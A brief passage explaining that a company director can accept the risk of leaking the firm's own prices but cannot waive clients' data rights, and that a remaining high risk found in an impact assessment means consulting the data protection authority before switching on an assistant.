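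A director can sign to accept the risk of leaking the company's own prices, but can't waive the rights of clients whose records could be exposed. If the impact assessment finds that a high risk to those clients remains, the company has to consult the data protection authority before it switches the assistant on.
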